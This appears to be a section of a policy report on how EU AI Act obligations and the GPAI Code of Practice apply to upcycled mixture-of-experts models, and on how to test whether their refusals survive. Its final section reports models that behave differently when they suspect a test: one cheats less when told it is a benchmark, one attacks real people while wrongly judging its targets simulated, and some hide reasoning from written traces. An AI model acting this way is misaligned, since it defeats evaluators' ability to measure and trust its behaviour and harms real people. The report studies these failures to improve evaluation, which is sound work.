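The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Qwen2-57B-A14B and its dense parent together used roughly 7 × 10²³, about 7% of that, so the stricter rules matter mainly for much larger upcycled models.

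*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can meet its obligations for models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code also informs how the European Commission assesses companies that choose another approach. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

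Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. Their Model Report explains to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable, and they must update it when they have reason to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". One such reason is a past or expected material change in the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave), or its tools and access. Further post-training could cause such a change.

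The examples do not include a change of architecture, so an exact conversion would probably trigger nothing by itself. Releasing M2 almost certainly would, because a trillion tokens of training would normally change the model's capabilities and could also change its propensities. Under the Code, propensities include making up facts and using capabilities in harmful ways. When a company changes a model deliberately, the report and the full assessment "need to be completed before the change is made available on the market".

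Architecture matters more directly when a company wants an exemption. The Code exempts a "similarly safe or safer" model from independent external evaluation and from publishing a summary of its Model Report. To qualify, the model can't score higher than a safe reference model on relevant benchmarks, except for minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. It also can't have any known differences from the reference model, including in "relevant architectural details", that could foreseeably raise the risk. Labs upcycle models to make them more capable, so the benchmark condition alone may rule out the exemption.

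The full assessment would overlap with the five-model comparison but not replace it. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A nerve-agent request falls under the first of these, while ordinary fraud or over-refusal might not count at all. Samwald and colleagues also require the following:

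- The Model Report must describe how scores compare across model versions. This could cover D0 and M2, but nothing obliges a lab to train D1 or test M0.
- Evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, which here could be M1, and to the raw outputs needed to measure KL divergence.
- Tests of safety mitigations must include adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks or fine-tuning attacks. The Code does not mention harmless fine-tuning.
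- Evaluations must be scientifically rigorous. The glossary lists sample size and statistical power as ways to show this, but gives no minimum numbers.

The 2025 text still seems to apply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) uses the original numbering for the part it analyses, so a major rewrite is unlikely, though there could be smaller amendments elsewhere.

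### What company safety policies add

Under the Code, each signatory must state in its safety framework when it will run lighter tests during development. The Code suggests trigger points such as elapsed time, training compute and development stages, but each company chooses its own. The company's policy therefore determines whether a conversion leads to new tests before the full assessment. OpenAI, for example, has set out how its safety work lines up with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

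A November 2025 framework on the website of METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, specifies when to run lighter and full evaluations and defines its risk tiers by model capability. A policy that defines tiers this way could miss the main danger of upcycling, which is that a model might lose its refusals without becoming much more capable. The model would stay in the same tier even though the safeguards required for that tier had weakened.

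The Code partly covers this case. Signatories must review their framework if safety measures "have become or are likely to become materially less effective" in a way that materially changes a model's risks. But a lab can't know that refusals have weakened unless it tests them. The simplest solution would be for the lab to name architecture conversion as a trigger point in its own policy, and to require lighter tests of M0 and M1 and the full assessment of M2.

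### When a company upcycles someone else's model

EU obligations also depend on who does the upcycling. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) summarizes the Commission's guidelines as treating further development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model upcycled by its original provider could therefore count as a new version of the dense one, though it is unclear whether this applies when the upcycling run is long enough to resemble a second pretraining.

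A company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if it makes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", according to the guidelines quoted by PYMNTS. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the threshold as more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

Upcycling can fall above or below the one-third threshold. Qwen2-7B was trained on 7 trillion tokens. The MoE made from it was trained on another 4.5 trillion and used about twice as many parameters per token, so upcycling took about 1.3 times the original compute. Nemotron-4 15B was trained on 8 trillion tokens, then upcycled on another 1 trillion at less than twice the compute per token, so upcycling took less than a quarter of the original compute. Both companies converted their own models, but the arithmetic would be the same for an outsider.

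An outside company could therefore convert a chat model and weaken its refusals, probably without becoming a provider under the Act. If it crossed the threshold of a third of the original compute, its obligations would cover only the modification, according to Orrick. Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove most refusals with far less compute than that, so the threshold is a poor guide to whether a changed model needs new safety tests.

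### Models that suspect they are being tested

Even a large, carefully designed test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems easier to oversee are weakening. In the technical paper behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

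In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. A small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, suggests that considering this can change what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the model cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered this to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). The author describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

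The effect on a refusal test could be large. Suppose M2 refuses 99% of harmful requests in conversations it treats as likely tests and 90% in others. If it treats 95% of test conversations but only 10% of real ones as likely tests, it will refuse 98.6% of harmful requests in the test and 90.9% in use. Adding prompts to the test would make the 98.6% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

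Comparing M2 with D0 removes this error only if both models respond to tests in the same way. Upcycling could change how the model responds, because recent web text contains many benchmark questions and discussions of AI evaluations. M2 could then appear to have kept D0's refusals when it has only become better at recognising the test. Comparing M0 with D0 avoids this problem if the conversion is exact, because the two models then give the same outputs whether or not they recognise a test.

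A model's suspicion that its situation is artificial can also make its behaviour worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A lab should therefore not dismiss a harmful answer on the grounds that the model seemed to think the situation was artificial.

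Reading a model's written reasoning won't reliably reveal whether it suspects it is being tested. 凤凰网 reports that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down the steps, and are better at leaving out specified content when told to. Anthropic has instead looked for signs inside the model. Its audit of Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But cheema argues that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

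A lab can estimate the effect on its own models by giving D0 and M2 the same prompts with and without a sentence saying that the prompt is part of a test. If the sentence changes M2's refusal rate more than D0's, the ordinary comparison is unreliable. Finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, because M2 might recognise the test without being told. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also examines whether models can tell evaluation from deployment. This evidence comes from some of the most capable models, but a small upcycled model may be much less sensitive to being tested.

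Prompts taken from real conversations, with users' permission and personal details removed, should be harder to recognise than benchmark questions. The lab could also release M2 to a small share of users at first, keep D0 for the rest, and compare how the two models answer the harmful requests they receive.
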